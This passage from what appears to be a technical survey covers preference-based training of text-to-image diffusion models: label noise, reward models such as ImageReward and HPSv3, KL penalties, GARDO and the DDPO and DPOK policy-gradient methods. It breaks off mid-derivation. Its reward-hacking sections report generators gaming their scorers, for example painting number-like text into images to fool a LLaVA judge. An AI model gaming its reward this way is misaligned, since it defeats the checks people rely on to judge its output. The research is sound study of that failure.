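To test the effect of errors, Wang and colleagues gave each comparison a 10 percent chance of being reversed during training. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, so the generator kept about four fifths of its improvement. They chose 10 percent as a rough estimate of how often people disagree. However, annotators in HPD v2 disagreed on 22 percent of comparisons overall, and on 35 to 38 percent when the models were close in quality. If all of the disagreement in these closer comparisons came from independent errors,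 the error rate would be 22 to 25 percent. The test shows that the method tolerates mild random noise, but human judgements of one generator's images may be noisier.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Pref-GRPO can make new comparisons during training, but a fixed dataset already contains whatever errors people made. Zhang and colleagues measured how labelling errors affect DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a generator on labelled pairs without a reward model. They randomly reversed some labels in Pick-a-Pic v2 and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the result. The table shows how much the model's ImageReward score rose from its original −0.15 with DPO and with Adaptive-DPO, the team's remedy for labelling errors.

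| Labels reversed | Gain with DPO | Share of DPO's gain that remains | Gain with Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 100% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 48% | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 32% | 0.46 |

At error rates $e$ of 10, 20 and 30 percent, DPO keeps less of its gain than the 80, 60 and 40 percent that the factor $1-2e$ predicts. That factor describes an average of votes, and training a neural network is more complicated.

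Adaptive-DPO builds on an earlier finding that networks tend to learn correct labels, which are usually the majority, before they learn wrong ones. The program keeps running averages of the generator's weights from earlier in training, which act as older versions of it. For each pair, it measures two things: how strongly these versions disagree with the label, $c$, and how much their preferences vary, $s$. It multiplies them to get $u = s \times c$ and gives the pair a weight of

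$$W = \frac{1}{1 + k u}$$

With $k = 10$, the setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pair with $u = 0$ keeps its full weight, and one with $u = 0.1$ counts half as much. The method also strengthens the training signal from pairs with a low $u$. In a check with 20 percent of labels reversed, pairs with a higher $u$ were more likely to have a reversed label. A drawback of the multiplication is that if all the versions contradict a label to the same degree, $s$ is close to zero and the label keeps its weight.

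On the original labels, Adaptive-DPO also beat a simpler remedy, which was to add labels from four reward models to each pair's original human label and train with DPO on the majority choice. The simpler remedy raised the ImageReward score by 0.47, while Adaptive-DPO raised it by 0.58. The advantage was smaller for SDXL, a stronger generator, which scored 0.95 with Adaptive-DPO and 0.87 with DPO.

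### Replacing hard labels with probabilities

A hard label records only which image won. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a probability $q$ that people would prefer the winner. DPO tries to increase a difference, and the paper's method, SmPO-Diffusion, multiplies that difference by a number proportional to $2q - 1$. A pair with $q = 0.5$ therefore has no effect on training, and pairs with clearer preferences have a larger effect. If $e = 1-q$ is the chance that a random person chooses the other image, $2q-1$ is the same factor as $1-2e$.

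The program scores both images with PickScore, treats the higher-scoring one as the winner, and converts the difference in scores into a probability. The individual user's choice affects the result only through its small influence on PickScore's training. For the picture of the girl who used to be a cat, the 25 human votes would give $q = 0.72$, but the method has no access to such votes.

SmPO-Diffusion also uses the generator to estimate the noisy latents that would have led to each training image, whereas ordinary DPO adds random noise to the image. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the median ImageReward score was 0.19 with DPO, 0.78 with the estimated latents, and 0.89 when the probabilities were added. The probabilities account for about a sixth of the improvement on this measure.

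### Whether minority taste survives

Zhang and colleagues describe unusual preferences as valid, but their method, Adaptive-DPO, gives them less weight along with the mistakes. Ordinary DPO already favours the majority when votes split 18 to seven, but the seven votes limit how far it goes, and Adaptive-DPO weakens that limit. This is a particular concern with Pick-a-Pic, where the person who made the unusual choice also wrote the prompt.

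The published results are scores from reward models, so they cannot show whether any legitimate taste was lost. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 are trained on many people's choices and mostly predict what is popular. A generator's scores could therefore rise if it stopped making images that only a minority likes. Favouring the majority is defensible when one generator has to serve everyone and has no information about the user, but a developer who describes all the suppressed labels as noise hides that choice.

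The alternative is to learn what each person likes. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, trained a network to score images on 50 visual dimensions, which they derived from about 500 attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood. A user's reward for an image is a weighted sum of its scores:

$$r_u = \lambda_u \cdot s(c, x)$$

Here $s(c, x)$ is the list of 50 scores for image $x$ and prompt $c$, and $\lambda_u$ is the user's list of weights. The program fits these weights to the user's past choices under the Bradley-Terry model. It starts from weights shared by all users and penalizes large departures from them, which helps when a user has made few choices.

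The researchers tested personal weights on 631 of the most active Pick-a-Pic users, setting aside 50 choices from each. Personal weights predicted about 77 percent of these choices correctly, compared with about 69.5 percent for shared weights. Even users with 11 to 20 training pairs benefited. Random mistakes can't be predicted from a person's earlier choices, so the improvement is evidence that some of the disagreement in Pick-a-Pic comes from consistent differences in taste. It may overstate how much of the disagreement is lasting taste, however, because users often make several choices for one prompt. If some of those choices were in the training set and others in the test set, the weights could partly reflect what a user wanted from that prompt.

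The program personalizes images by adjusting the starting noise in 30 rounds to increase the user's reward, leaving the generator unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a description of the user's taste from ten of their past choices, then used it to compare the personalized images with images generated without this adjustment. It preferred the personalized images 63 percent of the time. The users did not judge the images. Scores on four general measures, including PickScore and HPS v2, did not differ consistently between the two sets, so such measures may miss changes that matter to an individual user.

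## Reward models and how generators exploit them

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished image and predicts the score people would give the image. Training a generator on this predicted score raises it, but after enough training the score often keeps rising without the images getting better.

### From comparisons to a score

Xu and colleagues built the ImageReward model on BLIP, a network that had already learned to match images with text. BLIP turns the prompt $T$ and the image $x$ into lists of numbers, combines them through cross-attention, and passes the result to a small network that outputs the score $f(T, x)$. For each pair in which annotators ranked image $x_w$ above image $x_l$, training reduces

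$$-\log \sigma\big(f(T, x_w) - f(T, x_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a network supplying the hidden scores. The size of each correction equals the probability the model assigned to the rejected image. If the preferred image scores one point higher, the correction is 0.27, and if it scores one point lower, 0.73. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong, including those an annotator mislabelled. ImageReward soon began to overfit its training pairs, so the team froze part of the network.

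PickScore and HPS v2, also from 2023, use CLIP, another network that matches images with text. CLIP converts the prompt and the image each into a list of numbers, and the score is the inner product of the two lists multiplied by a constant. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on Pick-a-Pic in less than an hour on eight GPUs. When a user declared a tie, they trained the model towards a probability of one half for each image. Wu and colleagues trained HPS v2 the same way on HPD v2.

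Newer reward models start from vision-language models, which have learned far more about images. HPSv3, from 2025, uses the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and was trained on 48 GPUs. It predicts an average score and a spread for each image, and treats the true score as a draw from the resulting bell curve. If two images differ by one point, the ordinary formula gives the higher-scored one a 73 percent chance of being preferred. If each score also has a spread of one point, the chance falls to about 68 percent, so a label favoring the lower-scored image adds less to the loss. The larger network improved accuracy more than the spread did. According to *HPSv3*, accuracy on its own test set was 63.5 percent with CLIP, 76.3 percent with Qwen2-VL and the ordinary loss, and 76.9 percent with the spread added.

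Ban and colleagues built their 2026 reward model on a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters and trained it in a single pass through about 5 million Arena votes. They randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and added noise to make the score less sensitive to these superficial properties.

### How often the scores match people's choices

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher score to the image that people preferred in held-out comparisons. The table shows this accuracy in percent on the test sets of four datasets, and how often one person predicted or matched another's choice.

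| | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward (2023) | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore (2023) | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 (2023) | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| One person | 65.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 | – |

Annotators of HPDv3, the dataset used to train HPSv3, reached a "convergence" of 76.5 percent, compared with 59.9 percent for HPD v2. Convergence is a different measure from pairwise agreement.

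A reward model can predict a person's choice better than another person can because it learns what most people like. If 73 percent of people prefer one image, a model that always picks it is right 73 percent of the time, while two people chosen at random agree only 61 percent of the time. No model can do better than 73 percent on such a pair, so mediocre accuracy may partly reflect divided opinion. Wu and colleagues also compared each annotator with the group's average ranking and found 85.0 percent agreement, slightly above HPS v2's 83.3 percent. They had tuned HPS v2's training settings on the same test set, which probably raised its score a little.

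Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore "superhuman" because it scored 70.5 on Pick-a-Pic, while people scored 68.0. They add that these people did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. The test gives half a point when only the prediction or only the user's answer is a tie, which puts random guessing at 56.8. It has 500 examples, so each score has a sampling error of about two points and PickScore's lead over people is uncertain.

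Progress has been much slower on the ImageReward test, where all the images come from Stable Diffusion. Accuracy rose only from 65.1 percent with ImageReward to 66.8 percent with HPSv3. The highest accuracy *HPSv3* reports for this test is 67.5 percent, for a 2024 reward model called MPS. People agree with each other about as often as these models agree with the test's answers. If anything, the test favours clear answers, because Xu and colleagues took it from the annotators who agreed most with the researchers. Training a generator involves the same kind of comparison, between similar images from one model.

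Reward models are better at ranking whole generators than single images, because errors on single images partly cancel out in the average. The HPSv3 paper ranked 11 generators by their average score under each reward model and compared each order with people's ranking. The correlation was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPS v2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward.

### What a reward model leaves unsolved

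A reward model is cheap and fast, and it always gives the same image the same score, which makes runs easier to compare. Some training methods also use the model to calculate how each pixel affects the score. But the score still comes after the last denoising step, so it does not show which step produced the good or bad parts of the image. Some reward models can score noisy images, but those in the table were built for finished ones.

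Reward models also learn the habits and mistakes of the people who label their training data. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than CLIP did, and that these sometimes followed the prompt less closely. Wu and colleagues warn that HPS v2 may reflect the biases of its 57 annotators and checkers, and that its prompts underrepresent logos and graphic design.

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on a reward model with such a bias, an aesthetics predictor from LAION, an open-data organization. The predictor had learned from 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. As training raised the generator's score on prompts naming common animals, its naturalistic pictures turned into artistic drawings, although no prompt mentioned drawings.

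### Why high scores stop meaning good pictures

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as scores rising while people judge the images worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to each reward covering only part of what people want, such as beauty or a match with the prompt.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how the failure develops. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better output. Strong optimization then moves the generator towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

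A simplified calculation shows why the search ends up among unfamiliar images. Suppose the real quality of images varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is quality plus an independent error, with both following bell curves. Among familiar images, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. About one image in 6,000 then scores 4 or more, and images that score exactly 4 have an average quality of 3.2. Among unfamiliar images, suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2. About one image in 27 then scores 4 or more, but images that score exactly 4 have an average quality of only 0.8. A program that looks for high scores will therefore find most of them among the unfamiliar images, where a high score is weaker evidence of quality. If the feature that raises the score also damages the picture, as extreme saturation does, quality can fall below its starting point.

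The accuracy table gives some evidence that reward models make more errors on unfamiliar images. HPS v2's accuracy drops from 83.3 percent on HPD v2 to 65.3 percent on HPDv3, which contains pictures from newer generators and high-quality photographs. Some of the drop could come from harder pairs, but HPSv3, which was trained on such images, gets 76.9 percent of the same comparisons right.

Reward hacking does not require training. The HPSv3 team used a reward model to choose the best of several images, added noise to the winner, generated new versions from it and chose again. After several rounds with PickScore, the sample images were oversaturated and no longer matched their prompts well. A single round of selection seems much safer. Kirstain and colleagues generated images from varied noise and prompt wordings and used PickScore to choose one, and human raters preferred the chosen image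 to an ordinary one 71.4 percent of the time.

### Noise, stray text and repeated faces

The clearest early cases come from Black and colleagues' DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), a policy gradient method. One experiment rewarded the generator for images with larger compressed file sizes. The generator first added sharp edges and fine noise, which are hard to compress, and eventually produced only noise. File size was measured exactly, without a reward model, but it does not measure image quality.

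In another experiment, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt. When prompts specified a number of animals, the generator learned to add text resembling that number to the image. One image has "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The text influenced LLaVA's descriptions, so the reward rose without the generator learning to draw the correct number of animals.

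A third result is harder to classify. With LLaVA as judge, images of animals riding bicycles or washing dishes matched their prompts much better after training, but nearly all of them became cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes are usually cartoons in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily. The change in style would be reward hacking only under the second explanation.

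Much stronger generators have the same problem. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 [dev] once on PickScore alone and once on their own reward model alone. In both runs the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined. Even the best saved version from each run barely improved on the original model, and the automatic judges disagreed about which of the two was better. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, the PickScore version beat the original in 46.1 percent of comparisons and the version trained on their own reward model did so in 50.7 percent. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the figures were 51.7 and 41.7 percent. Training Ideogram 4 on a preference reward alone clearly made it worse, with win rates between 27 and 40 percent.

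The team then examined 205 failures of a version of FLUX.2 trained on a broader set of rewards and found two recurring faults. The generator put garbled lettering where the prompt asked for no text, for example on a napkin. It also replaced requested styles with cinematic photorealism. A prompt for a picture in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's illustrator, produced something close to a photograph.

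The images can also become too similar to each other. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) trained a generator of faces with DDPO and the LAION aesthetics predictor. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58. They compared 1,000 faces from before training with 1,000 generated from the same starting noise after training. The new faces clustered around the highest-scoring original and looked alike. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this, because it would still score one image at a time, and a generator that makes its best picture repeatedly gets the highest possible average.

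### Stopping early and penalizing change

The simplest defence is to stop training before the images deteriorate. Black and colleagues looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the decline. This requires manual inspection and gives up any real improvement from further training. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* adds that stopping early doesn't address the causes of reward hacking. A second reward model can help detect reward hacking. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward with the prompt "four wolves in the park", the LAION aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries.

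A KL penalty acts throughout training. It subtracts from the reward a cost for moving the generator's output distribution away from that of the original model, called the reference. If training could reach the optimum exactly, the probability of an image $x$ would be

$$p^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, $\tilde R$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference makes two images equally often, and the reward model wrongly gives the worse one 0.1 more. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained generator makes the worse image 2.7 times as often as the better one. With $\beta = 0.02$, it makes it 148 times as often. A strong penalty limits the damage from such errors, but it limits correct improvements by the same factor.

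*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO to score well on GenEval, an automatic test of whether images show the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. After 2,000 steps, the model scored 0.94 on GenEval without a penalty and 0.81 with one. Its score on HPSv3, another automatic measure that was not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.91 without the penalty and rose to 10.17 with it.

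Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is worth using. Black and colleagues trained without it and got higher ImageReward scores than a rival method that used it. They cite earlier work on language models suggesting that the penalty may achieve no more than stopping training early.

He and colleagues also tried leaving out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences in score. This reduced the damage slightly. In a run that rewarded legible text, the HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 8.32 without the division and to 8.11 with it.

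### Combining several rewards

An image that exploits one reward may do badly on another, so many developers use several. Ban and colleagues combined a preference reward with their yes-or-no questions about whether everything requested is present, which they call the faithfulness reward. They also added a constraint reward, based on questions that check for unwanted additions. The total for an image is

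$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\, z_{\text{constr}}$$

Each $z$ is a reward minus its batch average, divided by its standard deviation, so no reward dominates because of its scale. The switch $g$ is 1 if the prompt calls for strict obedience and 0 otherwise. Without the switch, the constraint reward also removed harmless background detail, and the win rate against the original FLUX.2 was 60.5 percent instead of 64.2 percent.

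After finding the garbled text and the drift towards photographs, the team wrote a detector for each. If either detector finds its fault, the program sets any positive preference reward to zero. For example, with the constraint reward off, a flagged image that scores 1.5 for preference and 0.4 for faithfulness drops from a total of 1.9 to 0.4. Images that pass get no bonus. The win rate was 63.5 percent with this method, but 52.6 percent when the team instead added a bonus for passing the detectors.

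Training with the detectors did not improve the overall win rate by itself. The version trained with them won more often because of clean text and faithfulness, and the version trained without them because of composition and style. Averaging the two versions' weights raised the win rate to 66.0 percent.

Those win rates came from Gemini, but people also tested this defence in blind votes on the live Arena leaderboard. The original FLUX.2 was rated 1133, the version without detectors 1190, and the averaged version 1202. The votes are good evidence that people preferred the pictures produced with the combined rewards. They don't show clearly whether the detectors helped, because the 12-point gap between the last two versions is within the 13-point margin of error.

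The method takes a lot of compute. With about 18 faithfulness questions per prompt, the vision-language model may have to produce some 20,000 answers at every training step. The detectors also cover only faults the team had already seen.

A more accurate reward model is another possible defence. In a small test of the HPSv3 team's repeated selection procedure, people compared 100 pairs of images and preferred those chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with ImageReward 87 percent of the time. The procedure also used the reward model to choose among four generators, so part of HPSv3's advantage may come from picking a better generator.

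### GARDO: penalizing only the suspicious images

GARDO starts from the observation that a KL penalty is useful only where the reward is wrong. He and colleagues therefore apply it to the images whose scores look least trustworthy. In their main experiments, each training step works as follows:

1. The program generates 24 images per prompt and scores them with the main reward.
2. It works out what share of the other images each one beats on the main reward, and subtracts the average share it beats on two other reward models, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetics predictor. An image that beats 90 percent on the main reward but only 30 and 40 percent on the others gets an uncertainty of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55.
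3. It applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, at first the top 10 percent. This share grows by a tenth when average uncertainty rises above its recent range, and shrinks by a tenth when it falls below.
4. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, as measured by DINOv3, an image-recognition network. A near-copy of another image loses almost all of its advantage. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.
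5. After updating the generator, it replaces the reference with the current model if the two have drifted too far apart, or if 100 steps have passed since the last replacement. Otherwise an outdated reference would hold back learning more and more.

The team tested this on two tasks, GenEval and writing legible text, with the latter scored by a text-reading program. The table compares the original model with versions trained in three different ways, after 600 steps on text and 2,000 on GenEval.

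| | Text score | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned the tasks about as well as unpenalized training and avoided most of the damage, which included noise and blurred backgrounds in the sample images. But on GenEval, its HPSv3 score ended below the original model's, while training with the ordinary penalty raised the score. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the run with the ordinary penalty used a weaker penalty and didn't divide by the standard deviation.

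GARDO may slow reward hacking without stopping it. When the text run continued to 1,400 steps, the text score rose to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell to 9.51 and diversity to 21.03. Each time GARDO replaces the reference, the generator can move further from the original model, so the total distance has no fixed limit. With DiffusionNFT, a different training method, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but diversity still fell by a third, to 14.57.

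Letting a generator move away from the original model can also help it with prompts unlike those it trained on. In one experiment, generators were trained on prompts with one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model produced the right number 1 percent of the time. GRPO with the same penalty for moving away on every image did so 9 percent of the time, GRPO without a penalty 28 percent, and GARDO 38 percent.

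The evidence for GARDO consists of automatic scores and sample images, with no new human judgements. The paper reports ImageReward and LAION aesthetic scores as tests on unseen rewards, although GARDO uses both models during training to decide which images to penalize. HPSv3 and PickScore are more independent tests, but they are reward models too, and a generator could learn to produce images that all of these models score too highly.

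## Policy gradients with one reward per image

A person or a reward model gives each finished image a single score, which training uses to update the generator's weights. One way is to keep the pretraining method but make high-scoring images count more. Policy gradients instead adjust the individual denoising steps, but every step that produced an image receives that image's score.

### Weighting images by their reward

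Lee and colleagues took the weighting approach in 2023. They combined 25 objects with colours, numbers and backgrounds to make about 2,700 prompts, such as "two green dogs in a city". Two labellers marked the resulting images as good or bad, and the team trained a reward model on about 23,000 of them. The reward model is a small network that takes CLIP embeddings of the image and prompt as input and predicts 1 for good and 0 for bad. They also trained it to tell the original prompt, such as "red dog", from altered versions, such as "blue dog" and "green dog", which made its predictions more accurate.

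The next stage trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to minimize

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[r(x, c)\,\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] \;-\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the likelihood of image $x$ given prompt $c$, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term raises the likelihood of each generated image in proportion to its score, so an image that scores 0.9 counts nine times as much as one that scores 0.1. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the method never pushes the generator away from a bad image, and an image that scores 0 adds nothing to this term. The right-hand term continues ordinary training on 625,000 captioned pictures from the web.

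Nine people then compared sets of images from the trained and original models on each of 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the trained model's images matched the prompt better. At least seven preferred the original model's image quality in 15 percent of comparisons, and the trained model's in 10 percent. The trained model sometimes produced oversaturated colours, duplicated objects or less varied images.

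Training lowered image quality, but much less with the additional data. The team measured quality with FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The original model had an FID of 13.97. Training on the labelled images alone raised it to 26.59. Adding 16,000 images that only the reward model had scored reduced it to 21.02, and adding the web pictures reduced it to 16.76.

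The team also tried using the reward model without training the generator. For each prompt, the original model made 16 images, and the team kept the four that the reward model scored highest. People clearly preferred these to randomly chosen images in 46 percent of comparisons on prompt match, with no loss of quality. When the trained model's images were compared with the selected ones, people clearly preferred the trained model's on prompt match in 20 percent of comparisons and the selected ones in 10 percent. On quality, they clearly preferred the trained model's images in only 3 percent and the selected ones in 20 percent. On these simple prompts, training was not much better than selection, but selection requires generating four times as many images every time someone uses the generator.

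### The likelihood of a finished image

A diffusion model cannot readily compute the likelihood in Lee and colleagues' formula. Many different trajectories can end in the same image, and the likelihood adds up all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

Programs therefore use the ordinary denoising loss instead. They add noise to the generated image, have the network predict the noise, and multiply the squared error by the reward. This loss comes from a bound on the likelihood, so reducing it tends to make the image more likely, but by an uncertain amount.

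Black and colleagues describe this approach as treating the whole image as one action. The model gets a reward for the finished image, and the calculation ignores the steps that produced it. They call the method reward-weighted regression. Lee and colleagues' procedure is a single round of it, but the cycle can be repeated with new images from the updated model. Black and colleagues tried two kinds of weight: the exponential of the reward, and a simple cutoff that kept the best tenth of the images. With exact likelihoods, exponential weights are known to give an approximate way of raising the expected reward while keeping the model close to its previous version. This justification doesn't hold for the denoising loss.

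### Denoising as a series of decisions

A single denoising step does have an exact likelihood, because the sampler draws the next latent from a known bell curve. Black and colleagues used this fact in DDPO, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, used it independently at about the same time. Both describe denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard framework in reinforcement learning for a series of choices:

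| Term | Meaning in an image generator |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current latent $x_t$ |
| Action | The next latent, $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | The bell curve $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ from which the sampler draws the action |
| Reward | $r(x_0, c)$ after the last step, and zero before it |

The total reward of a trajectory is simply the score of the finished image. The aim of training is to raise its average, $J(\theta)$:

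$$J(\theta) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\; r(x_0, c)\; dx_{0:T}$$

where $x_{0:T}$ stands for the whole trajectory. To find out how $J$ changes with the weights, take the gradient of the probability and rewrite it with the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x_0, c)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\,\big]$$

This is now an average over trajectories, so a program can estimate it by generating some. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting noise multiplied by the probability of each step. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. What remains is DDPO's gradient, in which $\ell_t$ stands for the log-probability of step $t$, $\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$:

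$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x_0, c)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \ell_1 + \nabla_\theta \ell_2 + \dots + \nabla_\theta \ell_T\big)\big]$$

The integral over all trajectories that lead to one image never appears, because the program knows which trajectory it took.

When the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a bell curve with average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the average is $(x_{t-1} - \mu)/\sigma^2$. The gradient therefore depends on the random part of the step, $x_{t-1} - \mu$. Suppose that for one number in the latent the network outputs an average of 2 with a spread of 0.5, and the sampler draws 2.5. The gradient is then 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. If the finished image gets a positive reward, training moves the average from 2 towards 2.5, which makes similar draws more likely. If the reward is negative, training moves the average the other way.

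The formula doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so the score can come from a person or from a program that measures file size. Another way to find how the score depends on the weights is to backpropagate through the whole trajectory, but this requires a differentiable reward model. Fan and colleagues add that it uses a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable.

### Reusing images and limiting the updates

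Because policy gradients assume images from the current model, a program would strictly have to generate new ones for every update. Importance sampling corrects for the difference. It multiplies each step's contribution by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

which compares how likely the step is under the new weights and under the weights that produced the image. In the example above, suppose an update moves the average from 2 to 2.1. A draw of 2.5 is now closer to the average, and the ratio is $e^{0.18}$, or about 1.20. DDPO generates 256 images at a time and uses them for four updates.

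The correction becomes unreliable when the old and new models differ too much. Both teams therefore use clipping, which they took from PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. In PPO's version, which DDPO follows, the program maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function keeps the ratio within $\varepsilon$ of 1. If the advantage is positive, the expression stops growing once the ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, so there is no further gain from making that step more likely. If it is negative, the same happens below $1-\varepsilon$. Both teams set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, which Black and colleagues describe as very small for reinforcement learning. The ratio of 1.20 in the example is far outside this range.

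Clipping limits the change since the last batch of images, but many small changes can still carry the generator far from the original model. DPOK adds a KL penalty to restrain this. Ideally the penalty would compare the finished images of the two models, but that again requires the likelihood of a finished image. Fan and colleagues prove that the sum of the differences at each step is never smaller than the difference between the finished images, so they penalize that sum instead. If both models use the same spread, it is

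$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c, t) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

If an average moves from 2 to 2.1 and the spread is 0.5, the penalty for that number at that step is 0.1² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.02. The program can calculate this after every step, so the penalty, unlike the reward, shows where in the trajectory the model has changed. The exact gradient also includes a term for how each step affects later penalties. Fan and colleagues left out this term because it took too much computation, and found that training worked well without it.

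### Policy gradients against reward weighting

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression at the same number of reward queries, since scoring images is often the most demanding part of training. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three rewards: small file size, large file size, and the LAION aesthetic score. DDPO reached higher rewards than both versions of reward-weighted regression on all three. Using each batch for four updates worked slightly better than using it for one.

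The two methods also differed in how often they collected new images. In 50,000 queries, DDPO generated about 195 batches of 256 images, while reward-weighted regression generated five batches of 10,000. To check whether this explained DDPO's advantage, the team ran reward-weighted regression with smaller, more frequent batches. This helped up to a point and then made training worse, and reward-weighted regression never matched DDPO. The advantage therefore seems to come at least partly from the gradient.

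No people scored images in these experiments. DDPO needs many scores, so using human judges would be expensive. At the rate assumed earlier of five cents and five seconds per judgement, 50,000 queries would cost $2,500 and take 69 hours. In a smaller test, training with 20,000 queries raised the average aesthetic score for the prompt "wolf" from 5.95 to 6.63.

*DPOK* includes human evaluation, but only of the trained models. Fan and colleagues used ImageReward scores to train a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each of four prompts. For comparison, they trained other models by reward weighting on the same number of images, 20,000 per prompt, and used a form of KL penalty with both methods. Eight people compared the results without knowing which method had produced each image. On average, they preferred the policy gradient's images for both prompt match and quality. The reward-weighted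 models often produced oversaturated colours, as Lee and colleagues' model had. The test was narrow, since it used only four short prompts and judged each model on the prompt it had trained on.

In another of the team's cases, the original model tended to draw whiskey when given the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name. After training with ImageReward, it drew flowers, and the score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Progress was slower with many prompts at once. Training on 104 prompts from a collection of photograph captions used 50,000 images and raised the average score from 0.22 to 0.55.

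### Why a shared reward is noisy

DDPO's gradient multiplies every step by the same reward, including steps that had nothing to do with it. This does not bias the result. Probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the weights are, so the average gradient of a step's log-probability is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big] = \int \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_{t-1} = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

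If a step has no influence on the reward, the reward varies independently of the step's random draw. The average of their product is then the average reward times the average draw, which is zero. The step's contributions therefore cancel out over enough images, but in any one batch they don't cancel exactly, and the remainder is noise.

A small example shows how much noise this can add. Suppose a generator has a single adjustable weight that shifts the average of every step by the same amount. Each step draws a random number $z_t$ from a bell curve with a spread of 1, and the reward is simply the draw at the earliest step, which can be called $z_1$. One trajectory then gives the gradient estimate

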